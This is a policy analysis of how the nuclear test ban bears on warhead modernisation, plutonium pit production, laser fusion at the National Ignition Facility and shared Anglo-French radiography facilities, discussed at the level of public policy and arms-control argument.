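Even with perfect measurements of a subcritical experiment, inspectors could not tell whether the laboratory wanted the data to check an ageing warhead or to help design its successor. The test ban permits both because its negotiators chose to ban explosions but not weapons development. Inspectors would have to examine the warheads themselves to find out whether maintenance has produced new weapons.

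### What counts as new

In a life extension programme, the weapons plants refurbish every warhead of one type over several years. Workers replace parts that wear out, such as seals, foams and batteries. In principle, each replacement has the same form, fit and function as the original, according to Spaulding's *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025). Spaulding works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the new American warheads. Engineers depart from the original design when nobody makes the old material any more, or when a modern part would be safer or last longer. No life extension programme has yet replaced the pits.

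A warhead can be called "new" because of its nuclear explosive package (the primary and secondary, which produce the yield), its military capability, or only its designation. A capability is new if the weapon can destroy a target or serve a purpose that it previously could not. These three do not always change together. The W76-1 submarine warhead gained a capability while its nuclear design stayed the same. The planned W87-1 will consist entirely of newly made parts but takes its number from a 1986 warhead.

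A nuclear test mainly provides information about the explosive package. Engineers can test a fuze, a tail fin or a casing as often as they like under any test ban.

### How the official definition moved

In January 2002 J.D. Crouch, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the Pentagon had no recommendations for new nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said in the same briefing that it might modify an existing weapon to attack hard and deeply buried targets, so he apparently did not count a modified weapon as new. The resulting proposal, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, would have reused the nuclear package of the 1.2-megaton B83 bomb, but Congress stopped funding it in 2005.

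The Reliable Replacement Warhead, which the government pursued from 2004 to 2009, was openly a new design. One version would have had a new type of pit, and another would have reused old ones. Its supporters wanted wider performance margins, so that ageing and small manufacturing differences would matter less. Condoleezza Rice argued in 2007 that this would make a return to testing less likely. But the government would have replaced tested warheads with an untested one to avoid tests, and that year the JASON advisers found that the certification plan needed more work. Congress cut off funding, and no warhead was built.

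President Obama's nuclear policy review of April 2010 rejected new warheads. Life extension programmes would use "only nuclear components based on previously tested designs" and provide no new military capabilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*. The administration preferred to refurbish warheads or reuse parts from other types. Scientific American's *No new nukes* noted at the time that a later government could still return to new designs.

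The pledge came under strain in 2012, when officials planned three "interoperable" warheads that would fit both land-based and submarine missiles. Some would have combined a primary from one weapon with a secondary from another, in pairs that nobody had exploded together. The administration said these would not be new warheads, because the components were not new. That was consistent with the 2010 wording, which required tested components but not tested combinations, though it is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "new".

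The Trump administration dropped the pledge in its 2018 review, which called for a low-yield submarine warhead and revived one of the interoperable designs as the W87-1. In the 2024 edition of its stockpile plan, NNSA wrote that "a partial refurbishment strategy is no longer adequate to meet mission needs".

The table lists the main programmes. Computer codes and old test records supported all of them, so the last column gives only other publicly known work.

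| Programme | What changed | Nuclear design | Tests and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1, delivered from 2009 | New fuze, refurbished parts | Tested | Missile flights |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead, ended 2009 | New warhead with wider margins | New pit in one version | Never built |
| W76-2, built from 2019 | Much lower yield | Tested primary | None announced |
| B61-12, built from 2021 | Guided tail, lower maximum yield | Tested | Drops of mock bombs |
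| B61-13, built from 2025 | Guided tail, high yield | Tested | Relies largely on the B61-12's |
| W87-1, in development | All parts newly made, new explosive and casing | Close to a tested design, with changes to the pit | Casing flights in 2022 (failed) and 2024 |
| W93, in early development | Lighter submarine warhead | Based on tested designs, according to the government | Still in design |

### The W76-1 and its fuze

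The W76 is the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal, with a yield of about 100 kilotons. Its old fuze detonated it at a height fixed before launch. In *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) calculated how much a new fuze improved the warhead's chances of destroying a missile silo.

A silo that can withstand 10,000 pounds per square inch of blast pressure is destroyed only if the warhead explodes inside a dome-shaped volume above it, with a radius of about 100 metres at ground level. About half of the missile's warheads land within that distance of the aim point, so about half would destroy the silo with the old fuze.

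The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed it much. A warhead higher than planned at that point will overshoot, and a lower one will fall short. Planners aim slightly beyond the silo, and the fuze sets each warhead to explode at the height where its path crosses the dome. Many warheads that would have flown over the target now explode above it. This raises the probability of destroying the silo to about 0.86 without making the missile more accurate.

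If misses scatter evenly around the aim point, the probability of destroying a target is

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the lethal radius and C is the typical miss distance. When R and C are equal, P is 0.5. To reach 0.86 with the old fuze, R would have to be about 1.7 times C. The Navy could have achieved that by cutting the miss distance from 100 metres to about 60. It could also have used a bigger warhead, but the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so the yield would have had to rise from 100 kilotons to around 480. Fitting that into the same small casing would have required a new nuclear package, and almost certainly nuclear tests. The fuze achieved much the same result with a radar and some electronics.

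Kristensen and colleagues say that the new fuze tripled the warhead's killing power, meaning that it would take three warheads with the old fuze to match one with the new, since three 0.5 chances of destroying a silo give a combined probability of 0.875. The gain looks smaller when measured by the number of silos destroyed. If the Navy fired one warhead at each of Russia's 136 silos, it would expect to destroy 117 instead of 68, or 1.7 times as many. With two at each silo, about three silos would survive instead of 34. These figures assume that every missile works and leave out Russia's mobile missiles and its submarines at sea.

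NNSA says the refurbished warhead "does not provide new military capabilities". An agency source stood by this after the article appeared, according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017), though a spokesperson declined to discuss the article. Britain, which uses the same fuzing system, said the refitted warhead's destructive power was unchanged. The yield is indeed unchanged, but the calculation concerned where the warhead explodes.

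The Pentagon's own statements support the critics. In its budget documents for 2016, it credited the fuze with "an efficient hard target kill capability". George Nanos, the admiral who ran the Navy's missile programme, had written in 1997 that a new fuze would let the W76 threaten hardened targets. NNSA's best defence is that the submarine force already had this capability, because the larger W88 warhead had such a fuze. But only about a fifth of submarine warheads could destroy hard targets before the change, and all of them can now. Neither government appears to have published a competing calculation.

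### Guided bombs and a smaller yield

The B61-12 is a refurbished aircraft bomb with a new tail that steers it. NNSA told critics that there was "no overall change in military requirements or capabilities", because the better accuracy allowed a lower yield. Outside analysts put the bomb's maximum yield at about 50 kilotons, against 360 for the most powerful version it was meant to replace. The arithmetic is reasonable, since halving the miss distance makes up for a cut of that size under the cube-root rule. But a smaller explosion also produces less fallout, and Spaulding argues that commanders might consider using the bomb in situations where they would have ruled out the old one.

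The B61-13 weakens NNSA's argument. The Pentagon announced it in October 2023 as a weapon for harder and larger military targets. It combines the guided tail with roughly the old 360-kiloton yield, so a lower yield no longer offsets the greater accuracy. But the United States tested its nuclear design decades ago.

The W76-2 is a W76-1 with most of its yield removed. Analysts believe that engineers disabled the secondary, which would leave only the primary's yield of about 5 to 7 kilotons. Supporters said that Russia might otherwise expect to use a small nuclear weapon without facing a comparable reply. Opponents answered that Russian radar could not distinguish the W76-2 from a full-sized warhead on the same missile. When the State Department published a paper defending the government's nuclear policy, Perkovich (2020) expected much of the debate to focus on its case for deploying the W76-2.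 The technical side was much less controversial. Earlier nuclear tests had already shown how the primary behaved, so the United States could add a new military option by using only part of a proven design.

### The W87-1 and W93

The W87-1 will be the first American warhead since the Cold War to consist entirely of new parts. It is to replace the W78 on land-based missiles. NNSA says the new warhead's nuclear components closely follow a tested design and that it needs no explosive test. But designers have accepted some changes to the pit, probably in the tube that carries the boost gas, to make it easier to manufacture.

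Safety is one of the main reasons for replacing the W78, which contains a conventional explosive that a crash or fire could set off, scattering plutonium. A less sensitive explosive would reduce this danger, but it takes up more room and drives the pit differently, so using it would require a different primary. The United States has about 540 older W87-0 warheads, which already use insensitive explosive, and plans to have only 400 land-based missiles. It could therefore retire the W78 now and still have a warhead for every missile.

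Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, in a foreword to Spaulding's report, explain why NNSA nevertheless plans 800 W87-1s. The warheads would allow the Air Force to put several on each missile again. The laboratories also want the practice, and federal law requires them to keep exercising the skills needed to design and produce weapons.

The W93, a lighter warhead for submarines, is at an earlier stage. NNSA's cost estimate rose from $14 billion in March 2022 to $22.9 billion in November 2023. The warhead has a new designation and may have a new nuclear package, although the government has said its design will draw on deployed and tested ones and will not need an explosive test.

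### What the laboratories say the experiments are for

In October 2025 Los Alamos described a purpose for subcritical experiments well beyond maintenance. According to Gibson, the experiments have given scientists data "to evaluate new weapons designs". Russ Olson, who directs the laboratory's weapons experiments in Nevada, told her, "We are evaluating new concepts and answering new questions regarding weapons design." He cited new designs and manufacturing methods, as well as plutonium ageing, as reasons to run more experiments, which the laboratory has scheduled into 2032.

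Neither the article nor Olson named a warhead, so their statements do not show that any particular experiment served the W87-1 or W93. They do establish that the United States uses subcritical experiments both to maintain warheads and to design them. The same measurement can serve either purpose. A recording of how a new pit implodes helps certify a replacement for an old part and also improves the code that predicts how a different pit would behave.

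An expert review of the stewardship plans in 1994 warned the Energy Department not to appear to be trading nuclear tests for better design tools. Spaulding, who quotes the review, thinks stewardship succeeded so well that it tempted designers to change more. His evidence also includes JASON's 2009 conclusion that programmes like those already carried out could keep the existing warheads working for decades without new designs.

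### The dispute over plutonium pits

New warheads need pits, and the United States has made very few since its Rocky Flats plant closed in 1989. The government now wants at least 80 a year, about 30 from Los Alamos and 50 from a plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. Los Alamos finished the first pit suitable for a W87-1 in October 2024. A federal court ruling the same month required NNSA to assess the combined health and environmental effects of the whole programme, as Spaulding (2024) reported in *The Energy Department just made one plutonium pit. Making more is uncertain*.

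Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Los Alamos had "just begun" producing pits. Defense Daily's *Energy Secretary* gives the goal as 100 pits during the Trump administration. On 15 October the department approved the cost and schedule of the main building at Savannah River, which let full construction begin (Defense Daily, *DoE Authorizes Full Construction of Savannah River Plutonium Facility*). A week later, in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accused NNSA of cutting corners on safety and avoiding financial oversight to solve a problem that did not exist.

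Their case rests on how slowly plutonium ages. JASON estimated in 2006 that most pits would last at least a century, and almost all the current ones were made between 1978 and 1989. The United States also has thousands of spare pits in storage. *Don't Pull the Trigger*, an opinion article in Common Dreams by opponents of the programme, reports that JASON completed a new study in 2025 and that NNSA has refused to release it. The article's suggestion that the results must be inconvenient is a guess.

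The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* reports NNSA's reply to critics, which is that federal law and national policy require the 80 pits and the agency cannot decide they are unnecessary. That explains why NNSA is building the plants but does not show that Congress should want them.

The rate of production is a better argument for starting soon. The stockpile holds about 4,000 warheads, not counting those awaiting dismantlement, and replacing all their pits at 80 a year would take 50 years. If Savannah River starts in the mid-2030s, the job would end around 2085, when most of the old pits will be about 100 years old. A pit life of a century is therefore a weaker reason to wait than it seems, if the United States intends to keep an arsenal of this size. But the present hurry has more to do with new warheads than with ageing. The first pits will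 go into new warheads, not the oldest existing ones, and at 30 a year Los Alamos alone would need 27 years to supply 800 W87-1s.

Asplund and von Hippel (2023), in *Dealing with a debacle*, warn that warheads built around the pits may depart from tested designs, which could lead to demands for new nuclear test explosions. Rebuilding an old pit to its original specification would carry less of that risk.

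### Russian and Chinese warheads

Russia and China have introduced new missiles since 1996, including Russia's Yars and Bulava and China's DF-41. Their warheads must at least have new casings and fuzes, but it is not publicly known whether the nuclear packages are new. Russia can choose from hundreds of tested designs. Analysts generally think China used its last tests, up to July 1996, to prove smaller warheads that its newer missiles could carry.

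A new missile is poor evidence of a secret test. A US National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2002 that rivals could not significantly advance their weapons through tests too small to detect. If that is right, any large improvement in Russian or Chinese warheads since 1996 came from earlier tests, permitted work or non-nuclear parts. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether any such improvement has occurred.

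### Whether the ban constrains design

India and Indonesia predicted in the 1990s that the nuclear powers would go on improving their weapons without explosions. They were right about the military capability of American weapons, but the largest improvements came from the fuze of the W76-1 and the guided tails of the B61-12 and B61-13. Neither the test ban nor a ban on simulations and subcritical experiments could have prevented these improvements, because engineers can develop those parts without plutonium. Governments could have limited them only through other agreements, for example on missile accuracy or the number of warheads.

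Supporters of the ban make a different claim, that it blocks radically new designs. Garwin and von Hippel give the example of Edward Teller's X-ray laser, a weapon that would have used a nuclear explosion to shoot down missiles. They accept that today's designers are less ambitious and mostly want safer primaries within a "design space" that past tests have mapped. No American warhead known to have entered service since 1992 has an untested nuclear package. France has gone a little further with its TNO submarine warhead. It never exploded the warhead in its final form, but the designers started from a deliberately tolerant concept that they had tried in the last French tests.

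This record is consistent with the claim but does not prove it. The armed forces may simply not have wanted radical designs after the Cold War, and Congress, not the test ban, ended the earth penetrator and the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Officials' promises about each programme are stronger evidence. They almost always say that a new warhead will need no explosive test, which is credible only if it stays close to a tested design. This requirement rules out many designs, at least for a country that wants compact, boosted warheads and confidence that they will work. A newcomer content with a crude bomb would be much less restricted, since the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested one.

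If experiments and codes improve, designers may also become confident in designs that differ more from those tested, and each certified change becomes a starting point for the next. The W87-1 differs modestly, with a changed pit and a new explosive. It is unclear whether the W93 differs more, because the government has not published enough about its primary for outsiders to judge what "based on" a tested design means.

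## The National Ignition Facility as a weapons and energy laboratory

Subcritical experiments stop before any fusion begins, so American weapons scientists have to study fusion elsewhere, mainly at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser building the size of three football fields at the Livermore laboratory in California. Astrophysicists and fusion-energy researchers use it too. Its best shots release nuclear energy in a sudden burst, yet the United States treats them as legal under the test ban, and few governments have objected.

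### What happens in a shot

NIF's target is a gold-coated cylinder a few millimetres across, with a capsule of deuterium and tritium hanging inside it. For a few billionths of a second, 192 laser beams heat the cylinder's inner walls, which give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the capsule's outer surface, and the recoil drives the rest of the shell inwards. At the centre, deuterium and tritium nuclei fuse into helium and release neutrons, which carry off about four-fifths of the energy. If the helium heats the surrounding fuel quickly enough, the reaction spreads before the fuel flies apart. X-rays compress a warhead's secondary in a similar way.

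Ignition here means that fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers to the target. The Department of Energy had planned to reach it in the 2012 fiscal year, but it took ten years longer. On 5 December 2022, a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. The target gain, which is the ratio of these two energies, was about 1.5.

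The record dates from 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.13. *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), a Russian news report from late November that still gives 8.6 megajoules as the record, describes the new capsule that made this result possible. The capsule's carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which keeps hard X-rays from heating the fuel too early. In older capsules the tungsten sat in a thin layer, and computer models suggested that the sharp jumps in density at its edges made the shell mix with the fuel. In the new ones the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. Two shots with this design produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one.

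An earlier shot with the new design had released only 5 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the later improvement to a better-made target and better delivery of the laser light, so small flaws still make a large difference.

Target gain leaves out most of the electricity the building uses. By a commonly quoted estimate, the lasers draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. The record shot produced 8.6 megajoules, about 3 per cent of that, which equals 2.4 kilowatt-hours. If a power station turned half of this into electricity and sold it at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the shot would earn 12 cents. A power station would also need 5 to 20 shots a second, whereas NIF had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025.

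### Who uses the laser and who pays

NIF's most direct weapons work is testing whether warheads would survive a nuclear war. On 1 October 2025, the laboratory exposed gram-sized pieces of plutonium, some from an old W87-0 pit and some from a newly made W87-1 pit, to the neutrons from a 3.6-megajoule shot. A warhead could be exposed to such neutrons if an enemy weapon exploded nearby. NIF's director told the facility's users that a recent shot had supported the W87-1's "survivability certification" (Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*). Such shots provide some of the information that the armed forces once got from underground weapon-effects tests.

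Other shots provide data for the simulation codes. Scientists measure how weapon materials absorb X-rays, how layers of material mix as they implode, and how hot plutonium gets under extreme pressure. When NIF was still a proposal, National Academies reviewers expected its plasmas to come closer to those in a nuclear weapon than any other facility's.

The same shot can serve weapons research and astronomy. In June 2025 a Los Alamos team put windows in the wall of the cylinder. The windows burned through just before ignition and let some of the X-rays out, but the fuel still ignited and released 2.4 megajoules. Qubit's *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) reports that the immediate aim is to see how test materials behave under intense heat and radiation, a key question for weapons researchers. Scientists could also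 use the X-rays to study how elements in the Sun absorb radiation.

The nuclear weapons budget funds NIF. In its request for the 2015 fiscal year, the Department of Energy moved $112 million for running NIF into NNSA's inertial fusion programme, after Congress asked for clearer accounts. An earlier department budget document listed the programme's aims, beginning with ignition as a routine tool for stockpile stewardship and ending with support for broader science. NNSA (2026) likewise cited the need to assess and modernise the stockpile when it approved a laser upgrade in April 2026. The upgrade will raise the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules. Brunton expects it to start operating in 2032 and to allow yields above 30 megajoules. In the meantime, the laboratory has had to lower the limit to 1.9 megajoules because debris was damaging the final optics.

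Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling* lists four programmes that share the laser time: inertial confinement fusion, weapons physics at high energy density, other national security work, and basic science. The laboratory's *Governance Plan* classes the first two as stockpile stewardship. None of the four is an energy programme, although energy researchers also learn a great deal from the fusion shots.

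NIF fired more than 400 shots in the 2016 fiscal year, and the 400th studied radiation effects for the Navy (*National Ignition Facility tops 400 shots*). An annual report from about that time, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Facility*, lists 38 shots for basic science, 33 for other national security work and 35 for developing new equipment. That leaves roughly 70 per cent of the shots, presumably for the two stewardship programmes. The shares may have changed since, but NIF still does basic science, with eight projects for 2026 that include studies of white dwarf stars and of iron near black holes.

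### How laser fusion came to be legal

The test ban's exemption for laser fusion began with a question about an earlier treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids non-nuclear states to have nuclear explosive devices. At the first NPT review conference, in 1975, Switzerland asked how the treaty applied to this new line of energy research. The United States answered that a fusion experiment was not a nuclear explosive device if lasers or particle beams set off the reaction in millimetre-sized pellets and a vessel contained the energy without being destroyed. It based this answer on its "present understanding" of a technology still at an early stage, according to *The Question of Pure Fusion Explosions Under the CTBT* (Jones and von Hippel, 1998). Few governments seem to have objected, and Germany and Japan took up the research.

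When President Clinton sent the test ban to the Senate in 1997, his administration relied on the 1975 statement. The treaty analysis *Article I* quotes it and concludes that energy releases at NIF "are not considered nuclear explosions". The 1975 wording also covers pellets of fissionable material. Read literally, it would allow a laser to make a plutonium pellet supercritical, which is hard to reconcile with the zero-yield standard.

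Zerriffi (2000), in *Legality of laser fusion under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, argued that the government was relying on the wrong treaty. Zerriffi worked for the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), an American group critical of the weapons programme. The NPT restricts who may have an explosive device, while the test ban forbids nuclear explosions by anyone, whatever produces them. He proposed treating ignition as the fusion equivalent of criticality, so any experiment that achieved it would count as a nuclear explosion. Under that rule, NIF would have first violated the ban in December 2022, when it achieved ignition.

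Senator Tom Harkin asked the Energy Secretary similar questions in November 1999. According to Zerriffi, the only response over the next five months came from John Holum, a senior State Department official, who told the *New York Times* that he thought the treaty had dealt with the matter but that it was a fair question.

Zerriffi is right that the 1975 statement does not settle what counts as an explosion, but the exemption has better support in the history of the treaty's negotiation and signing. In December 1995, during the negotiations, the Department of Energy's *The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the issue of nonproliferation* called NIF's proliferation risks "manageable". The department wanted to build NIF, so its judgment carries limited weight, but the study shows that the plan was public. India's draft that year would have banned laser fusion, and the conference did not adopt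 it. When Germany signed the treaty, it declared that nothing in it should hinder research into controlled fusion.

Some critics accept that this makes a violation hard to prove. In *Nuclear Fusion "Breakthrough"?*, Burroughs (2023), of the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, considers ignition a nuclear explosion and the experiments illegitimate, but concedes that critics cannot show an "indisputable violation". He suggests that the treaty's members could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion, but the treaty has to enter into force first.

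### Two kilograms of TNT

NIF's record yield of 8.6 megajoules equals the energy of about 2.1 kilograms of TNT, at 4.184 megajoules per kilogram. That is slightly more than the four pounds (1.8 kilograms) that the Clinton administration once wanted to allow for hydronuclear experiments. According to Zerriffi, Energy Department orders defined a nuclear detonation as a very rapid nuclear reaction that released the energy of more than four pounds of TNT.

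| Experiment | Energy (megajoules) | TNT equivalent | On the American reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned subcritical experiment | 0.0000003 | 0.1 milligrams | Permitted |
| Largest Los Alamos hydronuclear experiment, 1961 | 0.8 | 0.18 kg | Forbidden today |
| NIF, December 2022 | 3.15 | 0.75 kg | Permitted |
| Hydronuclear test at the four-pound limit | 7.6 | 1.8 kg | Forbidden |
| NIF record, April 2025 | 8.6 | 2.1 kg | Permitted |
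| NIF after its upgrade | Over 30 | Over 7 kg | Permitted |

The record shot released about 11 times as much energy as the 1961 experiment and nearly 30 million times as much as a planned subcritical experiment. The legal limit therefore depends on the type of device, not the energy released. Lasers may burn as much fusion fuel as the chamber can contain, but chemical explosives may not make plutonium supercritical even for a yield of one gram.

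Zerriffi warned that without a limit on fusion, yields of 100 or even 1,000 pounds of TNT might become acceptable. Livermore's plans are moving in that direction. Brunton's outline for the 2040s includes a new facility with yields above 200 megajoules, or about 105 pounds of TNT.

There is still a sensible reason to treat the devices differently. A hydronuclear experiment uses the explosives and plutonium of a weapon, so designers can apply the results to a warhead almost directly. NIF needs a building full of lasers to burn about 0.03 milligrams of fuel. Jones and von Hippel think the 1975 exemption rested on the fact that nobody could shrink the lasers and their power supply enough to fit on a missile.

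### The objection of 1998

Jones and von Hippel accepted that laser fusion was legal, but objected that the treaty analysis permits inertial fusion "and similar experiments" without defining "similar". Officials had debated a definition but failed to agree on one. Jones, Kidder and von Hippel (1998) report in *The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT* that the weapons laboratories wanted a broad exemption. The laboratories argued that if small fusion explosions were acceptable when driven by lasers, they should also be acceptable when driven by simpler and cheaper devices.

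The worry was that some of those devices might be portable. In one joint project, Los Alamos and a Russian weapons laboratory used chemical explosives to generate huge electric currents that heated a deuterium-tritium gas. The scientists hoped later to crush the gas with a metal cylinder. Jones and von Hippel estimated that a complete device of this type would weigh about 3 tons and might release 1 to 10 gigajoules, at least 100 times NIF's record. Its blast would be no stronger than that of an ordinary bomb of the same weight, but its neutrons could give a lethal dose to people in the open 200 to 500 metres away. The area affected would be comparable to that of a nerve-gas warhead.

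Such a weapon would need no plutonium or enriched uranium, so the inspections that verify the NPT would not detect it. It would be extremely hard to build. Russian laboratories had tried since the early 1950s to ignite fusion with chemical explosives alone, and had reached only about a tenth of the necessary temperature. IEER (1998), which shared the concern, expected pure fusion weapons to be "very difficult to create". Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the Second World War, doubted that the research would lead to one, but still urged Clinton to renounce the attempt. No state is known to have built one.

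Jones and von Hippel proposed two limits that would last until governments had openly reviewed the research. Experiments would produce no more than about 10¹⁴ neutrons, equivalent to some 60 milligrams of TNT, and would not use tritium. Deuterium alone emits enough neutrons for measurements but is very hard to ignite. The proposal added numbers that a laboratory could check, but it kept the distinction between devices by exempting lasers and particle beams. The limits would therefore not have applied to NIF, whose record shot produced about 30,000 times the proposed neutron limit.

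They also dismissed the argument that explosive-driven fusion was energy research. A one-gigajoule shot would produce about $14 worth of electricity and destroy the equipment that drove it. This cost argument is convincing for explosives but weaker for machines that can fire repeatedly.

### Laser facilities in France, China and Russia

The other large fusion lasers also belong mainly to weapons programmes. France's Laser Mégajoule, near Bordeaux, is the closest to NIF in design, with 176 planned beams and an energy of more than a megajoule. The French atomic energy commission built it to help maintain warheads after the last French tests, and gives academic researchers some time on it. In 2002, IEER and the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy demanded that France and the United States abandon both projects, according to *US groups call for NIF closure* (2002).

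China's largest known operating fusion laser, Shenguang-III in Mianyang, has 48 beams and delivers about 0.18 megajoules, less than a tenth of NIF's energy. It belongs to the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. In January 2025 Reuters reported that satellite images showed a much bigger building in the same city, with an experiment hall about 50 per cent larger than NIF's. Analysts identified it as a laser fusion centre from its shape, which gives little information about the laser inside. Russia is building a 192-beam laser at its weapons laboratory in Sarov. Its planned energy of 2.8 megajoules would exceed NIF's, but the project is years behind schedule.

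None of these has achieved ignition. NNSA stated in April 2026 that NIF was still the only facility that had. The exemption therefore benefits the United States most for now, though France, China and Russia have invested too much in similar machines to want a stricter rule.

### Agreements with private fusion companies

Ignition has also attracted investors, and in 2026 the American weapons complex signed several agreements with fusion companies. The largest is between the Livermore laboratory and Inertia Enterprises, which wants to build power stations based on NIF's approach. Inertia, which had just raised $450 million, licensed nearly 200 laboratory patents, and Livermore staff will use "the same ICF design codes used to achieve ignition" to help design its fuel targets (Inertia Enterprises (2026)).

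On 25 August NNSA signed a memorandum with Pacific Fusion, which was starting to build a research campus in Albuquerque. The memorandum commits no money and leaves specific projects to later agreements. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, spoke of capabilities that would support the nuclear deterrent while advancing American "energy dominance" (NNSA, 2026).

Pacific Fusion will use pulses of electric current instead of lasers, so the 1975 statement does not cover it. The company depends on the treaty analysis, which permits pulsed-power experiments as well as the undefined "similar" ones. In 1998 Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore physicist, suggested banning tritium in every implosion not driven by lasers or particle beams, which would have ruled out the fuel Pacific Fusion needs. The version he published later that year with Jones and von Hippel applied only to systems that used chemical explosives,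 so it would not have affected the company. The later version was better targeted, because Pacific Fusion's machine will fill a building and be no more portable than NIF.

A third company, Fuse, signed a five-year research agreement with the contractor that runs the Nevada test site (ExchangeMonitor, *Fuse expands NNSA footprint with five-year NNSS agreement*, 2026). Fuse claims the highest neutron yield of any commercial fusion company, at 1.27 × 10¹² neutrons in one shot (Proctor, *Fuse Touts 'Highest' Neutron Yield by Any Fusion Company*, 2026). That is about 1 per cent of the limit proposed in 1998 and less than a millionth of NIF's record.

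### What could separate energy work from weapons work

A limit on yield would be a poor way to separate weapons research from energy research, because power stations need large yields too. A plant that supplied a gigawatt of electricity from ten shots a second, turning 40 per cent of the heat into electricity, would need 250 megajoules from each shot, equivalent to about 60 kilograms of TNT. It would need more to power its own lasers. A limit strict enough to hinder weapons research would make such a plant impossible.

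Weapons and energy research differ more in what surrounds the implosion than in the implosion itself. Energy companies need cheap targets, efficient lasers and chamber walls that can survive millions of shots. Weapons scientists can accept one expensive shot a day if it gives them good measurements, and they want to put plutonium or warhead parts near the fuel. A government could therefore ban plutonium and warhead parts from an energy laboratory. Visitors could check for plutonium far more easily than they could judge why a scientist wanted a measurement. The government could also fund the laboratory from a civilian budget and publish the target design and results of every shot.

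Knowledge would still move between the two fields under such rules. An open result about how a capsule mixes with its fuel would still improve a weapons code, and scientists could change employers. At Inertia, the exchange begins with the weapons laboratory's staff and software. Separation would prevent particular experiments, such as the plutonium test of October 2025, and would help other countries believe that a plant was civilian.

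If laser fusion proves important for energy at all, Burroughs wants governments to separate it from weapons work, both nationally and internationally. NIF is an unlikely place to start, because the weapons budget pays for it and deterrence is its main mission, but new private facilities are more promising. NNSA has not yet agreed on specific projects with Pacific Fusion, so it could still specify in the contracts which materials may enter the chamber and which results the company must publish.

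## The British and French shared radiography facilities

Britain and France share a building called EPURE at Valduc, a French weapons site near Dijon, where each studies its own warheads and keeps the results to itself. Its X-ray machines photograph materials as explosives compress them. The two countries agreed to share the building in a treaty signed in London on 2 November 2010, and called the programme Teutates. A second centre, at Aldermaston in southern England, developed equipment for EPURE. Aldermaston is the main site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and maintains British warheads.

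### One building instead of two

Both governments had ratified the test ban and needed hydrodynamic experiments to check their computer codes. France decided in 2008 to build a new facility, according to slides by Vermare (2019) of the French atomic energy commission (CEA). Britain was planning its own, Project Hydrus, but stopped in 2010 shortly after obtaining planning permission, as RUSI's *Britain's Nuclear Projects* recounts. Quin (2021), a defence minister, told Parliament in *AWE Aldermaston* that the government had written off £117.7 million on Hydrus and moved components worth £71 million into Teutates.

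The treaty's final text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2012) lists saving money among its aims. France paid for the first phase of EPURE and Britain for the Aldermaston centre. From 2015 they were to split the cost of joint work equally, and each was to pay for work that served only its own programme.

Nobody outside the British and French governments can tell how much they have saved by sharing facilities. In 2010 the British prime minister's spokesman had no estimate, according to Arms Control Today's *UK, France Sign Nuclear Collaboration Treaty*. In September 2025 a British minister withheld the programme's cost because releasing it "would prejudice international relations" (Pollard, 2025, *Nuclear Weapons*). RUSI notes that costs have grown from a starting figure that the British government refuses to disclose.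 One building should cost less than two similar ones, but delays may have used up some of the saving. In the United States, Congress's auditors publish cost estimates for ZEUS and Scorpius.

### Three X-ray machines

EPURE's first machine, Airix, came from an older French site. It accelerates electrons and fires them into a tantalum target, which turns part of their energy into X-rays. The X-rays pass through the experiment to a detector. The flash lasts 60 billionths of a second, and crews can time it to within three billionths, according to CEA's 2020 brochure *10 Years of Cooperation Between France and the UK*. Metal moving at 3 kilometres a second travels about 0.2 millimetres during the flash, so the image is nearly sharp. At 20 million volts and 2,000 amperes, the beam has a power of 40 gigawatts, but because the flash is so short, it carries only about 2.4 kilojoules, enough to warm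 a cup of water by two degrees.

The second French machine is nearly a copy of Airix. The British one, Merlin, adds the voltages of ten electrical lines and runs at lower energy but with a much larger current, 200,000 amperes. It stands on a platform that floats on a cushion of air, so crews can push it back for maintenance.

A single radiograph shows the device from one direction, so it is most informative when the implosion is symmetrical. With three machines, designers can take images from three directions at the same instant to reconstruct an irregular shape, or at different moments to follow the motion. Scorpius will take four images, but all from the same direction.

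The programme met its first deadline and missed several later ones.

| Part of the programme | Treaty date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First X-ray machine (Airix) | 2014 | First experiment in October 2014 |
| Aldermaston centre | 2014 | Tested Merlin from 2015 to 2019 |
| British preparation area at EPURE | 2016 | Opened in 2019 |
| Second machine | 2019 | Second French accelerator in use since 2023 |
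| Third machine | 2022 | Merlin fired its first X-rays in November 2024 |
| Second firing point and waste plant | 2022 | No public announcement of completion found |

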